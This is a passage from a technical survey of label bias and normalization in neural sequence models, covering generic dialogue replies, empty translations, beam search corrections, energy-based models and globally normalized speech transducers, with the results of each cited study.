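For example, if the human reply scores 8 and each beam search reply scores 9, the human share is 5.8% and the sequence loss is 2.85. Raising the human reply's score to 11 increases its share to 55% and cuts the loss to 0.59.

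Scoring replies with logits lets the network learn to rank whole replies with little damage to its token predictions. If the network adds the same number to every logit at one step, the reply's score changes but the next-token probabilities stay the same. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a second model with the same sequence loss but with average log-probabilities as scores. In that model, the two losses conflict because both depend on the same token probabilities.

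The table shows the results with diverse beam search, a variant that makes the candidates less alike. Two annotators rated 200 replies from each source for specificity and sensibleness on a scale from 0 to 2, and the last column is the average of the two ratings.

| Training | Perplexity | BLEU | Distinct-2 | Mean rank of true reply | Specificity | Sensibleness | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
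| Token loss only | 19.69 | 3.97 | 5.87% | 44.7 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| With sequence loss on log-probabilities | 21.06 | 3.16 | 11.03% | 43.9 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| With sequence loss on logits | 20.16 | 2.43 | 12.48% | 35.1 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| Human replies | – | – | 28.89% | – | 1.60 | 1.47 | 1.53 |

The logit version doubled diversity and closed about half of the gap in human ratings, while perplexity rose only slightly. BLEU fell by more than a third. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because generic replies are more likely to share words with the reference, since there are many more ways to be specific than to be generic. The new model still ranked the true reply below chance, and it still sometimes produced "What do you do for a living?" when the question was unrelated to the conversation. The researchers suspect that the rough estimate of the partition function is one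 major reason.

### Whether normalization deserves the credit

The low probability of each "Mr" reply is correct if people use 100 names equally often, because each name should then get a hundredth of the probability. A globally normalized model fitted to the same data would give the same probabilities, by the theorem of Blondel and colleagues. The few-continuations argument explains why the mode is generic, but it applies equally to a perfect model, as in the earlier example of 100 specific replies. Label bias in the loose sense would require the model to give stock phrases more probability than their share of human replies, a comparison that Wang and colleagues don't report.

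The ranking test does not show label bias either. Stock questions fit many conversations, so a perfect model could also rank them above one particular human reply. Averaging log-probability over tokens adds to the effect. A ten-token stock question with a probability of $e^{-10}$ averages −1 per token, while a five-token reply with a probability of $e^{-8}$ averages −1.6. The stock question therefore ranks higher, although it is about seven times less probable.

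The improvement from 44.7 to 35.1 is also less surprising than it looks, because the sequence loss trains the model on nearly the same task as the evaluation. It rewards ranking the human reply above beam search outputs, some of which also serve as distractors.

Estimating the partition function from beam search outputs also changes which probabilities minimize the loss. Suppose people give a certain generic reply 3% of the time. With the exact partition function, the sequence loss is lowest when that reply has 3% of the probability over all replies. If the reply is always among the seven candidates used for the estimate, the loss is lowest when it has an average share of 3% among those seven. The other six have about 16% each, so the generic reply becomes about five times less probable than a typical alternative, even if people use it more than any other. The loss stops lowering its probability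 once it drops out of the beam. The estimate therefore makes replies more interesting by moving the model away from the data.

The log-probability version gives a hint of how much the negative examples contribute alone, because its scores still come from locally normalized probabilities. It achieved 78% of the gain in distinct-2, but only 30% of the gain in human ratings and 8% of the gain in mean rank. The rest could come from dropping local normalization or from the wider range of logits. At a perplexity of 20, a reply's average log-probability is about −3, and raising it to the maximum of 0 would multiply its exponentiated score by only 20.

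An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the scores and the negative examples independently. One pair of models would use logits, and the other pair would use log-probabilities multiplied by an adjustable factor, which removes the difference in range. Within each pair, one model would train against beam search outputs and the other against random samples, weighted to give an unbiased estimate of the full partition function. If the improvement comes from global normalization, the logit models should produce less generic text with either kind of negative example. If it comes from training against the model's own generic outputs, both models trained on beam search outputs should improve and the other two should not.

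The closest existing evidence comes from *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019), which keeps local normalization. The program generates a reply to each training input and tracks how often each reply has occurred recently. If a reply exceeds a chosen frequency, the program lowers that reply's probability for the input and raises the probability of the human reply.

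On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, the most common reply made up 37.4% of greedy outputs before this training and 9.8% afterward, compared with 10.0% of the human replies. Perplexity rose from 42.81 to 44.32. Raters preferred the new replies in 36.4% of cases and the old ones in 18.3%, with ties in the rest. On film subtitles, the most common reply's share fell from 20% to 0.6%, but perplexity rose from 70.81 to 75.71.

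Generic replies can therefore be greatly reduced without global normalization. He and Glass used different data and greedy decoding, so their experiments do not show whether global normalization would have helped further. Their method also made the model write long, ungrammatical replies at first, because the end marker appears in every negative example and the model learned to avoid it. He and Glass reduced the penalty on that token to a tenth, but some of the new replies still had nothing to do with the input.

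Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation* that penalizing frequent replies misses rare ones that are just as generic, and can encourage meaningless rare ones. They instead trained a "negative teacher" to give generic replies to each input and trained the dialogue model to differ from it. This worked better than earlier negative training methods.

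A rival explanation of generic replies does not involve label bias. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (2018) attributes them to the training data, where a universal reply follows far more distinct inputs than a specific reply does.

### Where few continuations do distort the output

The effect does occur when a program renormalizes probabilities after training. Developers often require a language model's output to follow a fixed format, such as valid code. The usual method removes forbidden tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that this changes the distribution over whole outputs.

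Suppose a model starts with "Mr" 90% of the time and "Dr" 10% of the time, and the output must be a name from a guest list. Every name the model would write after "Dr" is on the list, but only 1% of the probability after "Mr" goes to listed names. About 8% of the model's valid outputs (0.009/0.109) should therefore start with "Mr". But both titles are allowed as first tokens, so the program enforcing the list still chooses "Mr" 90% of the time, then divides all of that probability among the few names allowed after it.

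Training cannot correct this, because the restriction is applied after training and creates a new value of the future, $V$, that the model never learned. Dang and colleagues estimate this $V$ with a hidden Markov model that approximates the language model. They then generate many partial outputs in parallel and reweight them to remove the remaining error. In tests on function calls, database queries and sentences with required keywords, their method approached the correct distribution with far fewer parallel outputs than the usual method.

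### Why a correct long answer can lose to a wrong short one

Generic replies are a legitimate part of conversation, but an empty translation is almost always a mistake. Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, noticed a similar problem in a chat program, which kept suggesting short replies even after training on billions of examples. They accept that label bias in the strict sense does not apply here, so they explain the problem by what training achieves with limited data and capacity.

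Compare a correct reply $y^+$ of $\ell$ tokens with a wrong reply $y^-$ of one token. The difference between their log-probabilities has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\log p(y_1^+\mid x)-\log p(y_1^-\mid x)}_{\text{local margin}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=2}^{\ell}\log p(y_t^+\mid x,y_1^+,\dots,y_{t-1}^+)}_{\text{zero or negative}}$$

Only the first step of training compares the two replies directly. Suppose the correct first token has a probability of 95% and the wrong one 5%. The loss at this step is just 0.05, so further training can reduce it only slightly. If the correct reply has ten more tokens with a probability of 70% each, its total probability is 2.7%, and the wrong short reply is more probable, at 5%. Each extra token in the correct reply makes this error more likely, especially when there are many good ways to continue.

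Without other restraints, training would keep lowering the probability of a wrong reply that never occurs in the data. Sountsov and Sarawagi therefore blame the combination of local training with regularization, a penalty that keeps parameters small. They tested this on artificial data in which, regardless of sequence length, the most probable long sequence had a probability of 54% and the only short one had 40%. Without a penalty, a local and a global model learned the same margin. With a strong penalty, the local model ranked the short sequence first. With a medium penalty, the local model failed for all sequences of more than two tokens. The penalty applied at every step of the local model but only once in the global one, so the comparison somewhat favored the global model.

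In real dialogue data, the model's top reply was not always the true one. When it was not, in 27% of cases on Reddit and 21% on film subtitles, the model gave the true reply a higher probability at the first token where the two differed but a lower total probability. The share was higher for long Reddit replies. Some such cases would also occur in a perfect model, because the probability of human replies is spread over many possible long ones.

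Their globally normalized alternative picks a reply from a list of 100,000. When the true reply had more than eight tokens, the ordinary model never ranked it in its top five, while the global model sometimes did. But the global model also had a different architecture and used frequent replies as negative examples in training, so the gain may not come from normalization alone.

### Word rewards and length normalization

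Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, call the brevity of translations a case of label bias. In their example, a program translates the French "un hélicoptère" one word at a time and chooses "an autogyro", because three nouns split the probability after "a" and only one can follow "an".

Murray and Chiang argue that a real translation system can still overestimate a prefix, even though it has access to the whole source sentence. The end marker is an extreme case because no later word can lower the probability of a translation that has ended. For a sentence about British rowers, the empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1, and the correct translation fell below that value by the third step. A narrow beam still found a complete translation because the end marker ranked only 622nd at the first step and was dropped, but a wide enough beam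 would have kept it.

Two common corrections change the score $s(y)=\log p(y\mid x)$ of a translation with $m$ tokens:

$$s_{\text{norm}}(y)=\frac{s(y)}{m},\qquad s_{\text{reward}}(y)=s(y)+\gamma m$$

One correction for short output is length normalization, and another is to add a fixed reward $\gamma$ for each token. With $\gamma=0.64$, the reward adds about 9 nats to the score of a 14-token translation. Murray and Chiang tuned $\gamma$ on about a thousand sentences, raising it when the translations were shorter than the references and lowering it when they were longer. They describe the reward as a very limited form of global normalization with one parameter.

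The table shows BLEU for Russian–English translation, with the ratio of output length to reference length in parentheses.

| Correction | Beam width 10 | Beam width 100 | Beam width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 (0.90) | 23.3 (0.84) | 3.7 (0.31) |
| Length normalization | 26.2 (0.96) | 26.3 (0.96) | 25.3 (1.02) |
| Word reward | 26.5 (0.98) | 26.5 (0.98) | 25.7 (1.02) |

At a beam width of 1,000, the uncorrected system left 37.3% of the translations empty. Length normalization and a word reward each removed nearly all of the damage. Length normalization did better on German–English, with 31.0 BLEU against 30.6 for the word reward and 28.6 for the uncorrected system at a width of 50. The best word reward differed between languages and beam widths, so developers have to tune it for each system.

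These results show that wide beams hurt mainly because they find short outputs, but not why short outputs are so probable, since a length correction would help whatever the cause. Murray and Chiang expected more label bias in models with less training data, but the BLEU loss from wider beams followed no steady trend. Widening the beam from 10 to 150 lowered BLEU by 2.4 points with all the data, 3.6 with half and 1.9 with a tenth.

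Wide beams can also do harm when length plays no role. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* analyzes searches in which the scores contain random error. The highest-scoring of many wrong candidates tends to have a score that is too high by chance, while the score of the single correct candidate has no such upward bias. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 is 2.5 above it.

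### Local models without empty translations

In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) trained a German–English model on data with no empty translations, yet it returned one for 52.5% of 200 test sentences at a beam width of 512. They also found that empty translations do not persist in every model that normalizes at each step, which is evidence against local normalization as their cause.

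One suspected cause of empty translations is the end marker, which is the same token after every sentence. Because it is so common, the network gives it some probability even at positions where it never occurred in training. Using a different end marker for each output length reduced the share of empty translations from 52.5% to 2.5% and the log-probability of stopping immediately from −9.4 to −30.7, even though the model was still locally normalized. Outputs grew from 26% to 74% of the reference length, which was still too short.

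The training data also affected the rate of empty translations. Shi and colleagues removed English–German sentence pairs whose target length was unusual for their source length. Keeping only the most common 75% of lengths reduced empty translations from 42.5% to 20%, and keeping 50% reduced them to 1%.

Part of the problem came from label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to give a little probability to every wrong token. It lowered the references' average log-probability per token from −0.40 to −0.51, so a 20-token reference translation fell from −8.0 to −10.2. The empty translation fell only from −8.9 to −9.4, which made it more probable than the 20-token reference.

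Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, replaced the softmax with entmax, which also makes the probabilities sum to one but can set some to exactly zero. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 in the earlier example "she left", their version of entmax gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0, compared with 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for the softmax. Without label smoothing, softmax models gave the empty string more probability than the beam search translation in 4% to 23% of sentences, depending on the language pair. With entmax, the figure was below 1% for all six pairs. Strong label smoothing brought the problem back for several pairs.

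In *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021) cut off each reference translation at every possible point. Depending on the system, the model gave the cut-off version a higher probability than the full one in 34% to 56% of cases. Adding a loss that penalizes every such case lowered the rate to between 3% and 17%, with almost no change in perplexity. Locally normalized models with nearly the same likelihood can therefore differ greatly in their preference for short outputs. The added loss reduced the harm from wide beams but did not eliminate it, and it brought no improvement at the usual narrow widths.

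These results suggest that local normalization explains little of the brevity problem. Some of the problem may come from the training data. Yoshida argues in *Making the Most of your Model* that removing empty translations before training still leaves stray end markers elsewhere, and that a model can reasonably learn from these that a text may stop anywhere. Even a model that never returned an empty output could then have a single word as its mode.

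In *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, Riley and Chiang (2022) tested brevity and dullness together. They trained translation models on source sentences cut to between 0% and 100% of their length, so that a shorter source allowed more valid outputs. As the source shrank, outputs from wider beams became shorter relative to the references, and outputs in general became more repetitive and duller. Given 20% of a sentence about a TED speaker, a model wrote "A few years ago, when I was a kid, I was a kid." But random samples had nearly the right length and no excess repetition.

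The few-continuations argument predicts this pattern, but a correct distribution that splits its probability over more outputs would also have a less typical mode. Riley and Chiang then raised the entropy with label smoothing instead and found almost no effect on the length or repetition of beam search outputs. They concluded that a flatter distribution is not enough to cause the problem. However, label smoothing spreads probability over all tokens rather than only the plausible ones, so it imperfectly imitates a task with many good answers.

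## Normalizing over whole sequences instead of single steps

A globally normalized model is easy to define but hard to train. It gives each output $y$ for an input $x$ a score $s(x,y)$, and its maximum-likelihood loss for the reference $y^*$ is

$$L=-s(x,y^*)+\log Z(x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\exp s(x,y)$$

The number of terms in the partition function $Z(x)$ grows exponentially with the output length. A conditional random field can still compute the sum because its scores involve only neighboring labels, but in a neural text generator, each score depends on everything written so far.

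The gradient of the loss shows what an approximation has to supply:

$$\nabla L=-\nabla s(x,y^*)+\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\nabla s(x,y)$$

A training step raises the score of the reference and lowers the score of every output in proportion to its current probability. Researchers have replaced the second part of this update in several ways, and each replacement changes which scores training lowers.

### Summing over the beam

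For each training sentence, Andor and colleagues replaced the full sum with a sum over the outputs that beam search finds.

1. It runs beam search and checks at every step whether the beginning of the reference is still in the beam.
2. If the reference drops out at step $j$, the search stops there, which is called an early update.
3. The program collects the partial outputs in the beam, together with the reference prefix, in a set $\mathcal B_j$ and adjusts the model to lower the loss

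$$L=-s(x,y^*_{1:j})+\log\sum_{y'\in\mathcal B_j}\exp s(x,y')$$

If the reference stays in the beam to the end, the loss uses the final beam.

This sum leaves out every output the search misses, so it overestimates the probability of the reference. For example, if the exponentiated score of the reference is 100 and the rest of the beam adds 100, the estimate is 50%. A million outputs outside the beam with exponentiated scores of 0.01 each would add 10,000, making the true probability about 1%. These outputs don't affect the training loss until they enter the beam. The error does little harm in parsing, where the right analysis only needs to rank first, but it makes the scores a poor basis for sampling.

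Andor and colleagues used a simple feed-forward network for three tasks. The parsing figures are the share of words attached to the correct governing word. Sentence compression shortens a news sentence by deleting words, and its figures are the share of outputs that match the reference exactly.

| Task | Local, greedy | Local, beam search | Global, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging, average | 97.29% | 97.30% | 97.47% |
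| Parsing, Wall Street Journal | 92.95% | 93.59% | 94.61% |
| Sentence compression | 30.51% | 31.19% | 35.16% |

In tagging, global training removed about one error in fifteen. In compression, the global model performed about as well as a recurrent network and was roughly 100 times faster.

When compressing a sentence about Pervez Musharraf's appearance in court, the local model gave the empty output a probability of 0.16 and the greedy output 0.13, so beam search returned nothing. The global model gave the empty output a probability of less than 0.0001. Label bias in the strict sense may be the cause, because the compression model decides on each word from a window of nearby words, unlike the translation systems that also returned empty outputs.

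However, the comparison changes the training method as well as the normalization. The global models learned from the mistakes of their own beam search, while the local models learned by teacher forcing. Goyal and colleagues later removed this difference by training both kinds of model on their own search results. A second experiment by Andor and colleagues is more informative because it varies how much of the sentence the parser can read.

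| Parser with beam search | Without lookahead | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 81.35% | 93.07% |
| Global | 93.60% | 94.01% |

Without lookahead, the local parser lost 11.7 points and the global parser lost 0.4. The gap between them grows from 0.9 points with lookahead to 12.3 points when the parsers can't see later words, as label bias predicts. Learning from search mistakes might explain the smaller gap, but it is unlikely to explain the growth.

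The improvement also required retraining the whole network. On development data, global training of the last layer alone raised parsing accuracy from 93.32% to 93.45%, while training every layer raised it to 94.38%. Andor and colleagues trained each network locally first. Global training from the start was equally accurate but much slower.

### Requiring a margin over competitors

A model that only has to rank outputs does not need probabilities. Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, removed the final softmax from a recurrent network and trained the raw score $f$ of each prefix with a margin loss:

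$$L=\sum_{t}\Delta_t\left[1-f(y^*_{1:t})+f(\hat y^{(K)}_{1:t})\right]$$

Here $\hat y^{(K)}_{1:t}$ is the lowest-ranked partial output in a beam of width $K$. The factor $\Delta_t$ is zero if the reference scores at least 1 higher than this output, and otherwise measures how serious the mistake is. At the last step, the reference must outscore the best wrong output by the same margin.

In Wiseman and Rush's example, the reference is "a red dog runs quickly today" and the beam holds three candidates. If the reference falls out of the beam at "runs", the model incurs a loss, and the search restarts from "a red dog runs". The rest of the sentence therefore still contributes to training, whereas an early update would discard it. Wiseman and Rush found that early updates did not work well in this model, but could not explain why.

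The margin loss lowers the score of one competitor at a time and stops once the reference is far enough ahead. The scores therefore don't indicate how probable an output is, and they give neither a perplexity nor a distribution to sample from.

At a beam width of 5, the method raised BLEU from 29.8 to 33.2 for putting shuffled words in order and from 24.03 to 26.36 for German–English translation, and it raised parsing accuracy from 88.53% to 91.00%. With greedy decoding, parsing accuracy fell slightly, from 87.33% to 86.91%, so the method improved parsing only with beam search.

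Wiseman and Rush present the method as a remedy for label bias, exposure bias and the mismatch between token losses and sentence-level metrics. The mismatch seems to matter least, since replacing the BLEU-based $\Delta_t$ with a constant penalty in translation lowered the development score only from 28.45 to 28.21. Label bias in the strict sense cannot explain the improvement either, because the network reads the whole source first. Training on the model's own search results is therefore a likely cause, although the experiment does not isolate it.

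The method failed when training began from random parameters. Wiseman and Rush had to start from a network trained with the ordinary token loss and widen the beam gradually from 2 to 6.

### Pushing each local normalizer toward one

Self-normalization avoids the large sum by making its value known in advance. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss at each step:

$$L_t=-u_{y_t}+\log Z_t+\alpha(\log Z_t)^2,\qquad Z_t=\sum_{v}\exp u_v$$

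The penalty is zero when the local normalizer $Z_t$ equals one. In the "she left" example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give $\log Z_t=2.41$. Subtracting 2.41 from every logit turns the logits into log-probabilities, which removes the penalty without changing any probability.

According to *On the accuracy of self-normalized log-linear models* (2015), the purpose of self-normalization was speed, since a translation system that can use raw scores doesn't have to sum over the vocabulary during decoding. *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models* (2015) describes a variant that also speeds up training by computing the normalizer for only a random sample of the training data. In *Self-Normalization Properties of Language Modeling* (2018), subtracting the average log normalizer, measured on validation data, made the perplexity from raw scores almost identical to the true perplexity.

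If self-normalization makes every local normalizer equal to one, the partition function over whole sequences is also one. But the scores after any prefix still sum to one, so the prefix's continuations still receive all of its probability. Self-normalization therefore saves computation without removing label bias. It only provides a starting point for global training, as in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues.

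Self-normalization fixes the constant that the softmax ignores, while Wang, Che and colleagues (2022), in *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better*, use it to store information about the prefix. Their model gives a sequence of $k$ tokens the probability

$$p(y_{1:k})=\frac{q(y_{1:k-1})\exp u_{y_k}}{Z}$$

where $q$ is the ordinary language model and $u_{y_k}$ is the logit of the last token. Adding $\log 2$ to every logit after one prefix leaves its next-token probabilities unchanged but doubles its weight relative to other prefixes. Training draws samples from $q$ and weights them by the sum of their exponentiated logits, so the method needs no second network. The researchers report better results than comparable baselines in language modeling and translation.

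### Correcting a finished language model

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, keep an ordinary language model fixed and train a second network to correct it:

$$p(y)=\frac{p_{\text{LM}}(y)\exp(-E(y))}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_{\text{LM}}(y)\exp(-E(y))$$

A higher energy $E(y)$ makes the text $y$ less probable. In this form, $Z$ is the average of $\exp(-E)$ over texts that the language model generates, so sampling from the model gives an estimate of $Z$.

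Training avoids $Z$ altogether by using noise-contrastive estimation, which turns the problem into classification. The second network learns to tell human continuations $y^+$ from continuations $y^-$ by the language model:

$$L=-\mathbb E_{y^+}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp E(y^+)}-\mathbb E_{y^-}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp(-E(y^-))}$$

In this classifier, the log-odds that a text is human-written are $-E(y)$. For the best possible classifier, they equal $\log p_{\text{data}}(y)-\log p_{\text{LM}}(y)$, so $p_{\text{LM}}(y)\exp(-E(y))$ equals the data distribution and $Z$ is one.

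For example, suppose people reply "I don't know" 3% of the time and the language model does so 6% of the time. In an equal mix of human and generated replies, a third of the "I don't know" replies are human, so the best energy is $\log 2$, which halves the reply's probability from 6% to the correct 3%. The reply is then as common as it is among people, so it could still be the mode.

To generate text, the program draws many continuations from the language model and picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(-E)$. Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 for each output in their human evaluation. The program can only pick from these continuations, so a weak language model would require an impractical number of them. A weak model also makes training too easy, because the classifier can succeed by detecting obvious flaws. Deng and colleagues expect the correction to consist mostly of rejecting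 the worst samples.

Computing exact next-token probabilities would be even harder, because they depend on the average of $\exp(-E)$ over all continuations of each token. This average is another form of $V$, the value of the future.

The table gives perplexities on news text, where the models continued passages of 120 tokens with 40 more. The ranges are bounds estimated from 100,000 samples and are guaranteed to hold only as the number of samples becomes very large. At the last token, where an exact calculation is possible, the estimates were close to the exact values.

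| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 203 million | 14.89 |
| Larger language model | 408 million | 13.92 |
| Small model with left-to-right energy network | 406 million | 13.81–13.82 |
| Small model with two-directional energy network | 406 million | 12.38–12.42 |

The left-to-right energy network did barely better than a single locally normalized model of the same total size. Most of the improvement came from letting the energy network read the finished text in both directions, which a left-to-right generator cannot do because it has not yet written the later text.

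For 56% of the 333 test passages, more human raters preferred the two-directional model than the larger language model. Repetition decreased only slightly in a smaller version of the two-directional model and remained above the human level.

### Speech recognition while the speaker is still talking

Streaming speech recognition systems, such as live captioning programs, have to choose words before the speaker finishes the sentence. Ou gives this as an example of partial input making label bias more severe. *Global Normalization for Streaming Speech Recognition in a Modular Framework* (Variani, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents a globally normalized transducer for this task, with a partition function that can be computed exactly.

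A transducer is a network that turns audio into text. It divides the audio into short frames, and in the simplest version it outputs either one letter or a blank at each frame. Removing the blanks leaves the transcript, so the word "cat" can correspond to many alignments, depending on where the blanks fall. An ordinary transducer normalizes its scores at each frame, so in streaming mode it has label bias in the strict sense.

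Global normalization is difficult because it requires a sum over every possible alignment. With 32 output symbols and a blank, a recording of 1,000 frames has $33^{1000}$ alignments, or about $10^{1518}$. Variani and colleagues make the sum manageable by letting each score depend only on the audio and the last few letters. For example, if scores depend on the last two letters, every continuation adds the same score to any two partial transcripts that end in the same two letters, so the program can merge them.

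Let $c$ be the last few letters and $\alpha_t(c)$ the total weight of all alignments up to frame $t$ that end in $c$. Choosing the symbol $v$, a letter or a blank, at frame $t$ has a positive weight $\omega_t(c,v)$ and leads to a new context $c'$. The program computes

$$\alpha_t(c')=\sum_{(c,v)\rightarrow c'}\alpha_{t-1}(c)\,\omega_t(c,v),\qquad Z=\sum_c\alpha_T(c)$$

For example, adding "e" to the context "th" gives "he", and adding a blank leaves "th" unchanged. There are 1,057 possible two-letter contexts, counting the shorter ones at the start of a transcript. Each frame takes about 35,000 multiplications and additions, so 1,000 frames take about 35 million. The numerator of the likelihood is the same kind of sum, but only over the alignments that produce the reference transcript.

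Ignoring earlier letters does little harm to accuracy in this task. With local normalization, a streaming model with two letters of context had word error rates of 4.9% on clear recordings and 9.7% on difficult ones. A standard transducer, which uses the whole transcript so far, had rates of 5.1% and 9.8%. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

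Variani and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on 960 hours of speech, normalizing some at each step and others over whole sequences. The table gives word error rates on clear and difficult recordings. Streaming models could use only the audio up to the current frame.

| Context | Audio | Local normalization | Global normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | complete | 3.4% / 8.7% | 3.3% / 8.4% |
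| One letter | streaming | 7.0% / 17.4% | 5.5% / 14.0% |
| Two letters | complete | 2.8% / 6.7% | 2.8% / 6.7% |
| Two letters | streaming | 4.9% / 11.0% | 3.8% / 9.5% |

As the theory predicts, global normalization made almost no difference when the model had the complete recording, but it removed about a fifth of the errors on clear streaming speech. This is cleaner evidence than the beam experiments because training minimizes the exact negative log-likelihood for both kinds of model, without relying on search. The advantage on clear speech also appeared in two other network designs, but in one of them the error rate on difficult recordings fell only from 10.7% to 10.6%.

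Variani and colleagues conclude that global normalization closes more than half of the gap between streaming and complete audio. It does so for clear recordings with two letters of context, removing 1.1 of 2.1 points, but on difficult recordings it removes only 1.5 of 4.3 points, or 35%. Compared with the standard transducer, the improvement on difficult recordings is only 0.3 points, from 9.8% to 9.5%. This comparison puts the global model at a disadvantage because only the standard transducer's decoder combined alignments of the same transcript.

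A local model can also reduce label bias by delaying its output. Some transducers can output many letters at one frame, so they can postpone a decision until they have processed more audio. Limiting such a model to one letter per frame raised its error rates by more than a third. Part of a streaming system's apparent accuracy may therefore come from a delay that users of live captions would notice.

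The context does not have to be short. *Globally Normalising the Transducer for Streaming Speech Recognition* (van Dalen, 2023) keeps the transducer's full context, which makes the exact loss impossible to compute, so the paper approximates it.

### Why most training is still local

Ordinary maximum-likelihood training computes an exact loss at every token, processes all positions in parallel and needs no wrong outputs for comparison. The alternatives add work in training, generation or both.

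| Method | Training | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam-search optimization, beam width 6 | 1,458 tokens per second, compared with 13,038 for ordinary training | ordinary beam search |
| Self-normalization | a small penalty, which can use a sample of the data | no sum over the vocabulary |
| Residual energy-based model | a second network and 16 or 128 generated texts per prefix | up to 10,000 texts for each output |
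| Global transducer, two-letter context | about 35,000 operations per frame for the partition function | exact search for the best alignment |

The transducer's solution does not work for general text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a two-token context would require about $10^{14}$ operations at each position, and two tokens are far too few for coherent writing.

The benefit also shrinks as local models improve. *A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing* used a margin loss to train models that turn sentences into code. With recurrent networks, global training raised accuracy on flight questions from 75.63% to 76.32% and BLEU on Python code from 25.84 to 27.08. With a pretrained Transformer encoder and a larger set of database questions, accuracy was 73.79% before global training and 73.69% after. The researchers suspect that the pretrained model had already learned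 the local probabilities well enough. This fits the theorem that locally and globally normalized models can represent the same distributions when they read the whole input. However, the experiments differed in their tasks as well as their networks.

According to *Entriever* (2025), researchers still use energy-based language models, but mostly to score sentences, as in speech recognition. Dai and Du note in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) that drawing samples from such models takes much more computation.

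Recent general language models built around an energy are still small. The architecture in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) is incompatible with existing pretrained models, so its models had to be trained from scratch with limited compute. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) tested how useful such a model's energy is for choosing among its own predictions. In a 45-million-parameter model, picking the lowest-energy candidate out of eight lowered perplexity by only 0.02%.

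The largest recent example is the 1.03-billion-parameter model in *OpenEBFM* (Pu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), trained on up to about 10 billion tokens. Before predicting each token, the network starts from a random internal vector and updates it to lower an energy, using a single step in these experiments. It then feeds the updated vector into an ordinary softmax over the vocabulary. Training minimizes the usual next-token cross-entropy, so the model is still locally normalized. The energy helps compute next-token probabilities but does not score whole sequences. Pu and colleagues leave energies for longer blocks of text to future work.

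The results are promising at this scale. On 19 question-answering tasks, the largest energy-based model averaged 44.7% after training on one of three text collections, compared with 39.8% for a GPT-style model of the same depth. The smallest models scored 36.9% and 36.1%, respectively. The models trained on equal numbers of tokens, but the energy-based model does more computation per token.

Training also has to differentiate through the step that lowers the energy, which requires second-order gradients. Common software for splitting a model across several GPUs does not yet support these efficiently, so the largest model had to fit in a single GPU's memory.

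## Changing the loss on single tokens

Global normalization slows down training and helps little once a model reads its whole input. A faster approach is to keep the softmax and change what each token contributes to the loss. Many of these changes are meant to correct for word frequency, but frequency distorts ordinary training only under certain conditions.

### How frequency enters the gradient

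At a position where the reference token is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$. Its derivative with respect to the logit $u_v$ of a token $v$ is the token's probability minus its target:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_v}=p_v-\mathbb 1[v=y]$$

The target $\mathbb 1[v=y]$ is 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the third token is the reference, its logit rises by 0.8 times the step size, and the others fall by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 times the step size. The update also lowers the logits of sensible alternatives, such as "tea" when the text says "I like coffee".

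A token's logit therefore rises only where that token is the reference, so most updates push a rare token down. Suppose "The food was" continues with "good" in 99 training texts and with "superb" in one, and the model starts by giving each word a probability of 50%. Each of the 99 texts then pushes the logit of "superb" down by 0.5, and the other text pushes it up by 0.5. As "superb" becomes less probable, the downward pushes shrink and the upward one grows. At 1%, the 99 downward pushes of 0.01 exactly cancel the upward push of 0.99.

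The model then reproduces the true frequencies, so the many updates that lower the probability of "superb" are not an error. Greedy decoding will never output "superb" because it always picks the most probable word. A loss that raises the word's probability above 1% makes the model less faithful to the data, even if readers prefer the result.

Frequency does cause errors when a model has not learned to use the part of the input that matters. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imagined corpus that mentions the red shoes of brand A 1,000 times as often as the blue shoes of brand B. A model that ignores the brand predicts "red" almost every time. It gives the correct color for brand B a probability of only 0.1%, a loss of 6.9 nats. But the average loss over all the shoe sentences is just 0.008 nats, so learning the difference would lower it very little. If the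 two brands were equally common, the average loss from ignoring the brand would be 0.69 nats.

### Subtracting what is probable anyway

Li and colleagues, who measured the dull replies of early dialogue systems, proposed ranking replies by mutual information:

$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p(y)$$

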